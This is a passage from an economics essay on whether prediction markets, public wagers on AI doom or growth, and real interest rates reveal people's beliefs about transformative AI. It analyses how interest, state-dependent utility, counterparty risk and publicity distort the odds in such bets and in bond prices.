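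An increase of 0.72 points is far smaller than earlier estimates. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicts a bias of about 6 points in the same markets. He also reports that Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points for contracts priced at 20 or 80 cents with more than 100 days to run. He suggests that the problem may be overstated because real long-dated events are harder to predict, while his traders had equally good information at both horizons. This explanation seems weak because, although uncertainty should bring prices closer to 50 cents, events priced at 80 cents should still happen about 80% of the time if traders judge the uncertainty correctly.

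A more likely explanation is that the models traded at prices that gave too little compensation for the wait. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance and can earn a safe 8% should pay no more than 88 cents for No, which puts Yes at 12 cents. Even someone certain that the event won't happen should pay no more than 92.6 cents. With an average error of 2.8 points, many of the simulated prices must have been well below 12 cents, so whoever held No at the end had accepted a lower return than the safe asset's. The models clearly responded to the safe return, since they moved most of their money out of the market, but they didn't apply it consistently to the trades they still made.

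Maresca argues that language models should show the effect of waiting more strongly than people do, because they tend to behave more rationally in economic experiments. These prices are some evidence against this. Simulations like this are useful for comparing market designs, because the researcher knows the true probability and can change one rule at a time, but they are less useful for estimating the size of the bias among experienced traders betting their own money. The drop in participation is easier to trust than the small bias, because the theory predicts it and it was far too large to be due to chance.

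### Contracts on AI

None of these datasets isolates AI contracts with horizons of many years. Le divided Kalshi's markets into sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, he placed technology launches in a miscellaneous group, which he left out of the comparison between platforms. Only about 8% of the observations in Gebele and Matthes's accuracy test came from more than 180 days before settlement. Page and Clemen's trades are over a decade old, and Maresca's simulated event was unrelated to AI. The studies of real prices also depend on settled contracts, so they can't include any AGI contract that is still open.

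Extending the measured bias to longer waits doesn't work well either. Maresca applied Page and Clemen's fitted model to events two years away with true probabilities of 5% and 95%, and it gave biases of more than 30 percentage points, which he considers implausible.

For any AI contract, we can calculate how high Yes could trade even if everyone thought the event impossible. With four years to go and a required return of 5% a year, that price is about 18 cents if traders earn no interest on their stakes and about 4 cents if they earn 4%. If a contract on AGI trades at or below that price, we can't tell from the price alone whether traders give AGI a small chance or none.

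## Can people bet on AI if the winner may be dead or rich when it pays?

Interest can compensate a trader for waiting, but her winnings may still be of little use when they arrive. If transformative AI makes everyone rich, she will hardly notice an extra $1,000. If it takes her job, the same $1,000 may matter a great deal, and if it kills her, the money is worthless. Economists say people have state-dependent utility when a dollar is worth more to them in one outcome than in another. The odds they accept then depend on how much they expect to need the money in each outcome, as well as on how likely they think each outcome is.

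### The value of a dollar in two outcomes

Suppose Anna can pay p for a ticket worth $1 if TAI arrives by a certain date, and her credence that it will is q. She gains 1 − p if it arrives and loses p if it doesn't. Let v be the value to her of an extra dollar if TAI arrives, divided by its value if it doesn't. She should make a small bet of this kind if

q(1 − p)v > (1 − q)p.

The highest price she should pay therefore satisfies

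p / (1 − p) = v × q / (1 − q).

The odds she accepts are her odds of belief multiplied by v. If her credence is 50%, her odds of belief are 1 to 1. If money will be worth a quarter as much to her after TAI, she should accept odds of only 1 to 4, and anyone who reads her bet as a belief will think her credence is 20%. If money will be worth twice as much, she should accept 2 to 1, which looks like a credence of 67%.

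| Value of a dollar after TAI, relative to its value without TAI | Credence of 10% looks like | Credence of 50% looks like | Credence of 90% looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One tenth | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| One quarter | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| The same | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Double | 18% | 67% | 95% |

Under logarithmic utility, someone who expects to be four times richer after TAI values a dollar received then a quarter as much as a dollar now. The more growth people expect, the less they value a payout after TAI, so forecasts of extreme growth imply large corrections to the probabilities inferred from bets.

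*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) analyzes lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways of getting a probability from an expert. All three can misstate her probability if she has another stake in the event and an extra dollar isn't always worth the same to her.

Smaller payments don't help in that case, because v depends on the rest of Anna's life and is the same for a one-cent ticket as for a $10 one.

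Kadane and colleagues found especially extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium. Take the earlier example of a trader with logarithmic utility, $1,000 and a credence of 70%, who buys about 417 tickets at 60 cents. She then has $1,167 if the event happens and $750 if it doesn't, so a dollar is worth 64% as much to her if it happens as if it doesn't. Multiplying her odds of 7 to 3 by 0.64 gives 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. If a researcher then asks what she would pay for one more ticket, she will name the market price, whatever her credence. An investor who has already bought as many AI shares as she wants is in a similar position.

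### Hedging against AI

A translator who expects TAI to take her job has a reason to bet on its arrival. If her credence is 50% and a dollar will be worth twice as much to her if she loses her wage, she should pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if TAI arrives, even though it returns only 50 cents on average. Homeowners likewise pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back in claims.

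An engineer with shares in an AI company is in the opposite position. Suppose her credence is also 50%, but TAI would make her four times richer. She should sell tickets at any price above 20 cents. She and the translator can therefore agree on any price between 20 and 67 cents, even though they hold the same belief about AI. An observer who assumes that people bet only when they disagree would wrongly conclude that their beliefs differ.

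Some people bet on outcomes they don't want as an emotional hedge. A reader of the economics site Econlib (2010) explained that he generally bet against things he hoped would succeed, so that he would get either the result he wanted or some money. Someone who dreads TAI and bets on it for this reason would look more confident that it will arrive than she is.

In a market, these motives cancel out only if hedging in each direction balances. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders don't hedge when they showed that a price could equal the mean credence. If most traders expect TAI to make them richer, the price will be below their average credence, and competition won't correct it. A trader who thinks TAI is 50% likely but won't pay 30 cents for a ticket isn't making a mistake that others can exploit, because traders with the same expectations won't pay it either. Someone whose wealth doesn't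 depend on AI could profit by buying, but such people may be hard to find if AI transforms the whole economy.

### Wagers on an economic boom

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet that five people agreed to in August 2026 on whether AI would cause explosive growth in the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more before. The total stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% probability of fast growth.

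All payments rise with consumer prices. This protects the winners from inflation, but their winnings are still worth less to them if they are already rich. If a bettor on the fast-growth side has logarithmic utility and expects to be twice as rich in a boom, she should accept these odds only if her credence in a boom is above 33%. If she expects to be four times as rich, her credence should be above 50%.

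The bet settles as soon as the statistics show a qualifying quarter, which reduces the problem. Someone who was only 15% richer by then, and expected no further gains, would need a credence of just over 22%. But the value of an extra dollar to someone depends partly on the income they expect, and anyone who sees 15% growth in a year may expect much more to follow.

The same correction applies to sceptics. If a boom would make a sceptic twice as rich, losing the bet would hurt her less, and she could accept these terms with a credence as high as 33%. If both sides expect to be twice as rich, the credence that divides them is 33%, not the 20% in the agreement. A sceptic who expects a boom to destroy her livelihood, and so double the value of a dollar to her, should take the bet only if her credence is below 11%.

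MacAskill has arranged for any winnings to go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The value of winning therefore depends less on his own future wealth than on how useful a donation would be during a boom. The donation might arrive when such charities urgently need money, or after the important decisions about AI have been made.

Holden Karnofsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan covers both an economic boom and a collapse. Under the terms Caplan published in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These odds imply a probability of 17%, but a dollar would be worth much less to Karnofsky in a boom and much more in a collapse.

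Suppose Karnofsky gives the two outcomes a combined chance of 20%, and a dollar is worth a quarter of its normal value to him in a boom and twice its normal value in a collapse. If he thinks a boom has a 15% chance and a collapse 5%, he should refuse the bet. If he gives each a 10% chance, he should accept. But the agreement also cancels the payment if either man dies first, so if half of all collapses killed at least one of them, he should refuse even at 10% each. The bet works better as a public record of who was right about AI than as a measure of Karnofsky's credence.

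### Paying the pessimist first

A bettor who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect her winnings if she's right, so her v is zero and she won't bet at any odds. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay her now and for her to repay a larger sum if the world survives. She can use the money in the meantime, even if the world later ends.

The economist Garett Jones, writing at Econlib (2012), called this arrangement an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects the premium at the start and pays out only if nothing goes wrong. One reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed something similar earlier, and another suspected that the idea was economists' folklore.

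Yudkowsky made such a bet with Caplan. Under the terms published by Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then, even if a catastrophe has killed 99% of people.

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, made a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo in 2024. Grilo, who had become doubtful about spending charitable money on AI risk, gave PauseAI €10,000. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo planned to direct the money to an animal welfare charity.

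Colbourn has since accepted Yudkowsky's terms as well. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan had announced the bet by late April 2026, so its term was between 3.7 and 4 years.

The stakes in all three are 1 to 2, which could be mistaken for a 50% chance of doom. That would be right only if the pessimist were indifferent between a dollar now and a dollar, after inflation, at the end. Suppose instead that she values a dollar now as much as b dollars at settlement in a world that is sure to survive, where b is what she could earn by investing it. If her credence in doom is d, she expects to repay 2(1 − d) dollars for each dollar she receives, and she breaks even when

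d = 1 − b/2.

| Bet | Time to run | Yearly cost to the pessimist, after inflation | Break-even chance of doom if she can earn 5% | Break-even chance if she can earn 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% | None needed |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 years | 21% | 40% | 2% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 to 4 years | 19% to 21% | About 40% | 2% or less |

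The same repayment can therefore suit people with very different beliefs. Someone who could earn 20% a year would have profited from Yudkowsky's terms even if she thought doom impossible. Colbourn, who holds cryptocurrency and shares in start-ups, said he expected them to more than double in value over the term of his bet with Grilo if humanity survived.

One bet with Yudkowsky pays out only if the world survives, so the winner would be alive to collect. A reader commenting on Caplan's post said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. This tests the claim that such an AI would destroy the world, but not whether anyone will build one soon.

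### Is it only a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner objected in a comment that, without the public debate, the 2017 bet was just a loan. Yudkowsky received money that he must repay with interest unless the world ends, and the same is true of anyone with a mortgage.

For someone with savings, the objection is stronger than the break-even figures suggest. Suppose Anna takes the 2026 terms and intends to repay. At a return of 5%, she needs to keep about $415 invested to have $500 in 2030. The bet gives her $250 to spend now, but she can no longer spend the $415. If she wants to enjoy her last few years, she should refuse the bet, even if she is 90% sure they are her last.

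The bet can help her only if she has no savings left to spend, or intends to repay from future earnings. Even then, another loan may be cheaper. If she can borrow $250 at 10% a year above inflation, she will owe about $356 in 2030, $144 less than she would owe Caplan. She is equally likely to have to repay either debt, so her credence in doom is no reason to prefer the bet to a bank loan. In reply to *Betting on bad futures*, an online discussion of a similar proposal, someone wrote that the way to bet on the end of the world is to take out loans.

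The optimist's credence in doom matters just as little. If the world ends, he loses the repayment, but he would also have lost any shares or bonds he had bought instead, so he only has to compare what the bet and those investments would pay if the world survives. Caplan recognised this, describing the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. Someone who thought doom 50% likely could reasonably lend on his terms if she wanted the money for 2030.

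A person who expects the world to end soon still has more reason to spend early, and so is more likely to want a loan. But the terms she accepts depend mainly on how much she would have to pay for credit elsewhere.

Caplan turns the objection against the pessimists. He thinks they obviously would borrow heavily to enjoy the time that remains if they took their own view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But a pessimist can take doom seriously and still have no reason to borrow. If she gives doom a 30% chance by 2030 and can borrow at 10% above inflation, she has a 70% chance of owing about $1.42 for every dollar she borrows. On average she repays about a dollar, so she gains nothing unless she has some other reason to spend early. Heavy borrowing makes sense only for people who are much more confident of doom or can borrow very cheaply. Even they would have to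 face the debts if they were wrong, and they would get less pleasure from each additional holiday.

### Reasons to accept an expensive loan

Colbourn accepted a rate of about 21% partly because banks had refused him a mortgage. He had substantial assets, but his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency, and already had one such loan, but the interest rate could rise and a fall in the market could force him to sell. An expensive loan from a private individual may therefore have been the best one available to him. This makes the bet more rational, but it also means that its terms depend on his access to credit as well as on his fears.

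He cared more about publicity. He wanted to show that he took the danger seriously and to challenge people who dismissed it, and a bank loan would have attracted no attention. He would have preferred to bet against someone who wanted to speed up AI development, because a bet with someone who shared many of his concerns was less useful as a challenge.

He also thought that €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would at the end of 2027. An advocate who expects a crisis soon should be willing to pay a lot for early money, even if she thinks doom is fairly unlikely, provided that donations could reduce the risk now and would come too late after the crisis.

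Grilo expected his investments to earn about 5% a year after inflation, so he needed the bet to return €1.20 for every euro he paid. He was promised €2, and he expected to collect about 90% of the possible benefit. He thought animal welfare donations would be nearly as useful in 2028 as in 2024, so he could support his favourite cause by waiting. The bet was partly a trade between two donors with different priorities, and they could have gained from it even if their views on extinction had been much closer.

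Yudkowsky had stranger motives for the bet. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 and had been impressed by Caplan's success. He joked that he could use Caplan's luck to save the world by getting him to bet on its survival. In a comment on Caplan's post, he warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability of doom, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of the probability he gave to doom by 2030.

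### Will the loser pay?

Counterparty risk, the chance that the loser can't or won't pay, affects bets on AI in much the same way as a change in the value of money. Suppose Anna bets on TAI against Ben, and neither puts up money in advance. If she wins, Ben will pay her with probability c. The odds she should accept are her odds of belief multiplied by v and c. If her credence is 50%, a dollar is worth a quarter as much after TAI, and the chance of payment is 80%, she should accept odds of 1 to 5, which would look like a credence of 17%.

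The two problems can also be connected. If TAI arrives, a programmer who bet against it may lose her job as well as the bet, and so be unable to pay. A shareholder in AI companies would be a safer opponent, since she would grow richer if she lost the bet.

The bettors in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describe their agreement as an honor commitment backed by reputation. They have put nothing into escrow (an account held by a third party until the bet settles), so each can invest the stake in the meantime. This avoids the opportunity cost that keeps traders out of long-dated markets. But Albanie and Cohen each have to trust Ho to pay $100,000 up to seven years later. The agreement consists of three separate bets between named pairs, so everyone knows who owes what to whom.

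In a prepaid bet, only the pessimist can default, because the optimist has already paid. Escrow would protect the optimist but defeat the purpose of paying the pessimist early. To receive $250 under the 2026 terms, Colbourn would have had to put most or all of the $500 repayment in escrow at the start, leaving him with less money to use before 2030 than if he had not bet.

A house is better collateral, since the pessimist can live in it while it secures the debt. Jones thought people could write uninsurance policies worth up to their entire net worth. He suggested that a pessimist might repay $2 after a dozen years for each dollar received if she had collateral, and perhaps $4 if she didn't, which is about 6% and 12% a year. An optimist who would accept a certain $2 should want $4 if he thinks he has only an even chance of being repaid. Part of the apparent confidence that the world will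 survive may therefore be compensation for the risk of default.

Collateral is difficult to arrange between private individuals. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to put up his house, but was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He could have used an automated contract on a blockchain, but he would have had to lock up much more cryptocurrency than he owed in case its price fell. The bet with Grilo went ahead largely on trust. Grilo thought the payment to a charity made Colbourn more likely to honour his side.

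A pessimist who expects to die within a few years may care little about what people will think of her in 2030, so reputation gives her less reason to pay than it gives most people. One reader of Caplan's post suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk depended on how strongly he believed in the danger, and that Caplan would need to reassess it as AI developed. But someone who has spent her career warning about AI will also want people to trust her if she survives, which gives her good reason to pay a debt as small as $200.

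Long bets can also outlast the people who make them. Yudkowsky's debt passes to his main heir if that person inherits more than $200 of value from him, and any repayment can go to Caplan's heirs. Another reader of the 2017 post thought the most important uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. In the bet with Karnofsky, death cancels the payment, but a substitute judge will still name a winner.

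Bets also need a way to decide who won. Karnofsky let Caplan judge their bet because official statistics might leave out strange forms of production, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky wins if Caplan considers it plausible that output crossed either limit. That standard is generous to him, but it still depends on Caplan's honesty. The growth bet instead uses an official series and specifies how to handle close results. Its terms exclude recoveries from recessions and don't count AI systems as people. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors haven't chosen one yet.

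Exchanges avoid many of these problems by collecting stakes in advance, but they can cancel bets. According to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (2026), Kalshi accepted $54 million in bets on when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. After air strikes killed him, Kalshi said it did not allow betting on death, cancelled the wagers and refunded the stakes. Traders who had correctly predicted his removal were furious. If a trader thinks an exchange might do the same after an AI disaster, she should lower the odds she accepts, as she would with an unreliable private opponent, because a refund would return her stake without paying her winnings.

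### Bets made for an audience

How strongly a public bet indicates sincerity depends on how much it would cost to bet insincerely. Suppose someone with no fear of AI wanted to look like a committed pessimist. Under Colbourn's terms with Caplan, she would receive $250 and need to set aside about $415 to repay it, so pretending would cost her about $165 in today's money. Many campaigners would gladly pay that for a widely read blog post. Under his terms with Grilo, pretending would cost nearly €7,000, so insincerity is a much less likely explanation.

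Pretending to expect fast growth would also be expensive in the growth bet. Someone who gave fast growth a 5% chance but bet $25,000 alongside Albanie and Cohen would lose $18,750 on average. Their bet is therefore good evidence that the two men find explosive growth much more likely than most people do, although the effects of wealth and trust make their exact credences hard to infer.

Readers of Econlib disagreed about whether a $100 bet meant anything at a professor's income. One thought that $1,000 at odds of 5 to 1 would send a real signal. Another replied that $100 was still $99 more than a one-dollar bet. A reader also complained that the sums in the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky were trivial compared with what the two men would earn over 13 years. It would be more useful to compare the stake with the bettor's wealth and with the value of the publicity, because a student who risks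 $500 may be more serious than an executive who risks $10,000.

Sceptics can also offer bets to get attention. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Alexander, a prominent blogger, to bet on what AI would do over the next three years. In the subtitle, he complained that this was the only way to get people to take scepticism seriously. He may well have been confident of winning, but the offer would have drawn attention to his scepticism even if Alexander had declined.

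Reputation is also worth different amounts in different outcomes. A pessimist who bets on the end of the world gets attention at once, but nobody will be left to credit her if she is right, and critics can bring up the bet for years if she is wrong. She might accept this if she thinks public concern about AI matters most before 2030. An optimist, by contrast, can enjoy being right and will never have to admit that he was wrong. A pessimist may therefore believe her own forecast and still refuse to bet, because she wants to protect her credibility, has no use for the loan or doesn't trust her opponent.

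People who make public bets are an unusual group. One Econlib reader who liked betting said that persuading others to bet was "like pulling teeth", and that he usually suggested it when someone sounded especially certain. Caplan waited nine years for a second person to accept his end-of-the-world terms. Such bets will come from many confident people and hardly any who are unsure, so their average odds would be a poor guide to what AI researchers or the public believe.

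The odds of a bet between two people stay fixed even if a sincere bettor later changes his mind. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person staked $5,000 against another's $25,000 that a crash would come by the end of 2026, which implied a chance of one in six. The person who bet on a crash later put his chance of winning at one in eight and acknowledged that he now expected to lose money. On an exchange, he could have sold his position and the price would have moved, but he had nobody to sell to, so the published odds still implied one in six.

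## Are interest rates and share prices a bet on transformative AI?

Few people make public bets on AI, but millions own bonds and shares. By the time a 30-year government bond is repaid, TAI may have made the world richer or wiped out humanity, so the price investors pay for the bond should depend partly on how likely they think those outcomes are. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) therefore contain a forecast of TAI. Inflation-linked bonds show these rates fairly directly because their payments rise with consumer prices.

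### Why abundance and extinction should both raise interest rates

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now. People who expect to be dead by then have even less reason to save. If enough people expect either outcome, they save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

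Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule. With extinction risk as a separate term, it reads

r = ρ + σg + d.

Here r is the yearly real interest rate, g is expected yearly growth in consumption, and d is the yearly chance of extinction. ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption a year later. σ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and in the standard model it also measures their risk aversion.

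Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1 (logarithmic utility). With ordinary growth of 2%, the real interest rate is then 3%. If everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for TAI, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but humanity had a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 8%. Real rates in the data they collected never went above 5%.

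Few investors can be that sure of a boom, and a 5% yearly risk adds up to a 79% chance of extinction within 30 years. More moderate beliefs have a much smaller effect. Suppose TAI would make money worthless, through abundance or extinction, and investors give it a 25% chance of arriving before a bond matures. They should then pay 25% less for the bond. That discount adds 3 points to the yearly yield on a ten-year bond, but only 1 point on a 30-year bond. The table assumes a baseline real rate of 3% and a single payment at maturity.

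| Chance that money becomes worthless before the bond matures | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 20-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.4 points | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |

A boom that starts late would add less. After two years of 30% growth, a dollar would still be worth about 60% of its value without the boom.

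### What the bond market seemed to rule out

US 30-year real rates averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were not pricing in a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction within 30 to 50 years. They thought markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less.

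Low yields are good evidence that investors did not expect TAI soon, but weak evidence against a moderate chance by mid-century. A 50% chance of TAI within a decade should add about 7 percentage points to the ten-year rate, which would be hard to miss. A 25% chance within 30 years should add only one percentage point to the 30-year rate, which has moved by more than that in a few years for other reasons.

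Both claims depend on real interest rates rising with expected growth. Chow and colleagues compared rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the next 10 years, and over 15 and 20 years where data allowed. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth, but the comparison has few independent observations because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. Their paper adds better tests, comparing real rates with forecasters' expectations of long-run growth and with bursts of valuable patents, and using inflation forecasts to estimate real rates in 89 countries. They report a clear link between real rates and expected growth, contrary to some earlier studies, which they think measured expected inflation badly. But the data include no economy where people expected growth of 30%.

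There is no comparable record for extinction, so the evidence comes from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People who expect a disaster they would survive may instead save more as a precaution. The prospect of a severe AI accident that left most people alive but poorer could therefore lower real rates.

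### Could investors believe in TAI while rates stay low?

Chow and colleagues allow that the market may be wrong, in which case they estimate that investors who expect TAI soon could make $1 trillion from US government bonds alone by betting that real rates will rise. Such an investor could borrow bonds, sell them, buy them back later at a lower price and keep the difference. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose 44% of its price. But the bet helps her only if other investors change their minds before TAI arrives, since the money may be of little use to her afterwards. The prospect of profit therefore corrects the market less reliably for TAI than for an election.

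Many bondholders may also have no view on TAI. Pension funds and insurers buy long bonds to match payments they owe, whatever they think of AI. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin contrasts financial markets with people in San Francisco staking tens of billions of dollars on a second industrial revolution. He also discusses a viral essay from February 2026 describing a scenario in which AI wipes out white-collar incomes by 2028. Share prices reportedly fell after it appeared, which Halperin takes as a sign of how far ahead investors look. The fall could also mean that many investors had never considered the scenario before, since the essay was a story and contained no news.

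The Ramsey rule assumes that a dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), raises a different objection, which is that growth also brings better goods. Suppose TAI makes Anna four times richer, which by itself cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. If a dollar can then buy medical treatments that nobody can buy today, it may be worth as much to her as before, in which case she has no reason to save less. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that a 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper acknowledges that a growing variety of goods could keep rates flat or lower them. This objection does not affect the argument about extinction.

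People might also save more in order to own capital before TAI arrives, because if AI takes over human jobs, wages will go to whoever owns the AI. More saving usually lowers interest rates, but Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that this competition for capital would raise them. In his model, each household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when TAI is invented. Bonds don't count towards that share, so they have to pay more interest to compete with capital. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, even though the return on capital falls as people accumulate more. The model assumes that households have the timelines of Metaculus forecasters or of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Maresca acknowledges that most households probably don't. If his mechanism is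 right, low interest rates are even stronger evidence that households don't share those timelines.

Maresca has since built a model in which AI lowers interest rates rather than raising them. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to lose income, so they want to save more even while the economy booms.

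Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection by arguing that rich people's choices dominate asset prices and that growth above 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone. Neither reply fully answers Maresca's argument, because the rich in his model hold mainly risky assets and growth reaches only 11%. Maresca's seems the most serious objection to treating low rates as evidence that investors don't expect a boom. It doesn't explain how rates could be low if investors expected extinction, because then nobody would have a reason to save.

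### Bond yields around new AI models

Researchers can study how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than the level of rates. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and compared these changes with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years.

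Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The decline began 10 to 15 days before release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

The result is suggestive but not conclusive. After adjusting for the number of bonds they checked, Andrews and Farboodi found that random dates would produce changes this large about 4% of the time when the window covers 15 days on each side of the date, and about 13% of the time when it covers 30 days on each side. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so their windows overlap, which makes it hard to tell which release moved yields.

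Andrews and Farboodi's evidence is stronger when they separate the releases by how forecasts changed. Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17, and this pattern was statistically significant in both windows. The pattern is difficult to explain if yields were responding to something unrelated to AI. But if they were responding to changes in the expected date, they should have risen around the other 13, and they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases brought some good news, since the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around them. This is weak support, because that forecast was already above 95% by late 2023 and had little room to move.

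If good AI news made TAI seem more likely, the Ramsey rule predicts that yields should have risen, but they fell. Taken literally, a simple model implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. The second figure adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases, so the yearly chance would have had to be at least 2.9% at the start. Yet the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the combined contribution of impatience and growth to the rate would have had to be negative. Andrews and Farboodi also find the estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

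One possible explanation for the fall in yields is Maresca's shift of wealth between households. Another is that AI enriches people who save a large share of their gains, partly in safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose a third explanation, that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with growth while spending on pensions and health care rises much less. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points, although they give 101 in a footnote. If the figure is 70, an average release would need to add only about 0.01 percentage points to expected growth to explain the fall in ten-year yields.

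This is a much more plausible change in beliefs than the simple model requires. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should fall if investors think the debt has become safer. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds another complication, because it found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone could download and run. This might fit an explanation based on who receives the profits, since freely available models should spread the gains more widely.

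Investors seem to react to AI news, which weakens the objection that bond traders ignore AI. But none of these studies establishes that investors are reacting to the prospect of TAI rather than to smaller changes in growth, profits or public finances. Also, if faster AI progress can lower yields, low yields are weaker evidence that investors don't expect TAI.

### Why real yields have risen

On 31 March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which Halperin described as the highest in 20 to 25 years. It had risen by 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022. If the whole rise came from a growing belief that TAI would make money worthless, it would correspond to an extra 29% chance of this happening within 30 years. Halperin attributes the increase since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and thinks rates are still far below what confident belief in TAI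 would produce.

The natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed, has risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. To test several explanations for the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimated the rate daily from bond prices with four models. They then added up its changes in three-day windows around different kinds of news.

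Christensen and Rudebusch attribute about 20% of the rise in the natural rate to news about government deficits, and they think even that may be too high because they counted fiscal events generously. Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of the rise. Most of it happened on other days, which they call a puzzle. AI releases made the puzzle worse, because the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in the windows around them. The AI dates follow Andrews and Farboodi's work, so this fall is a check on that work with different measures of interest rates rather than independent evidence from new events.

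AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting TAI, because companies borrow heavily to build data centres. Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) cites some estimates that AI investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. This demand for capital builds up over months as companies sign contracts and issue debt, so an event study of model releases could easily miss it.

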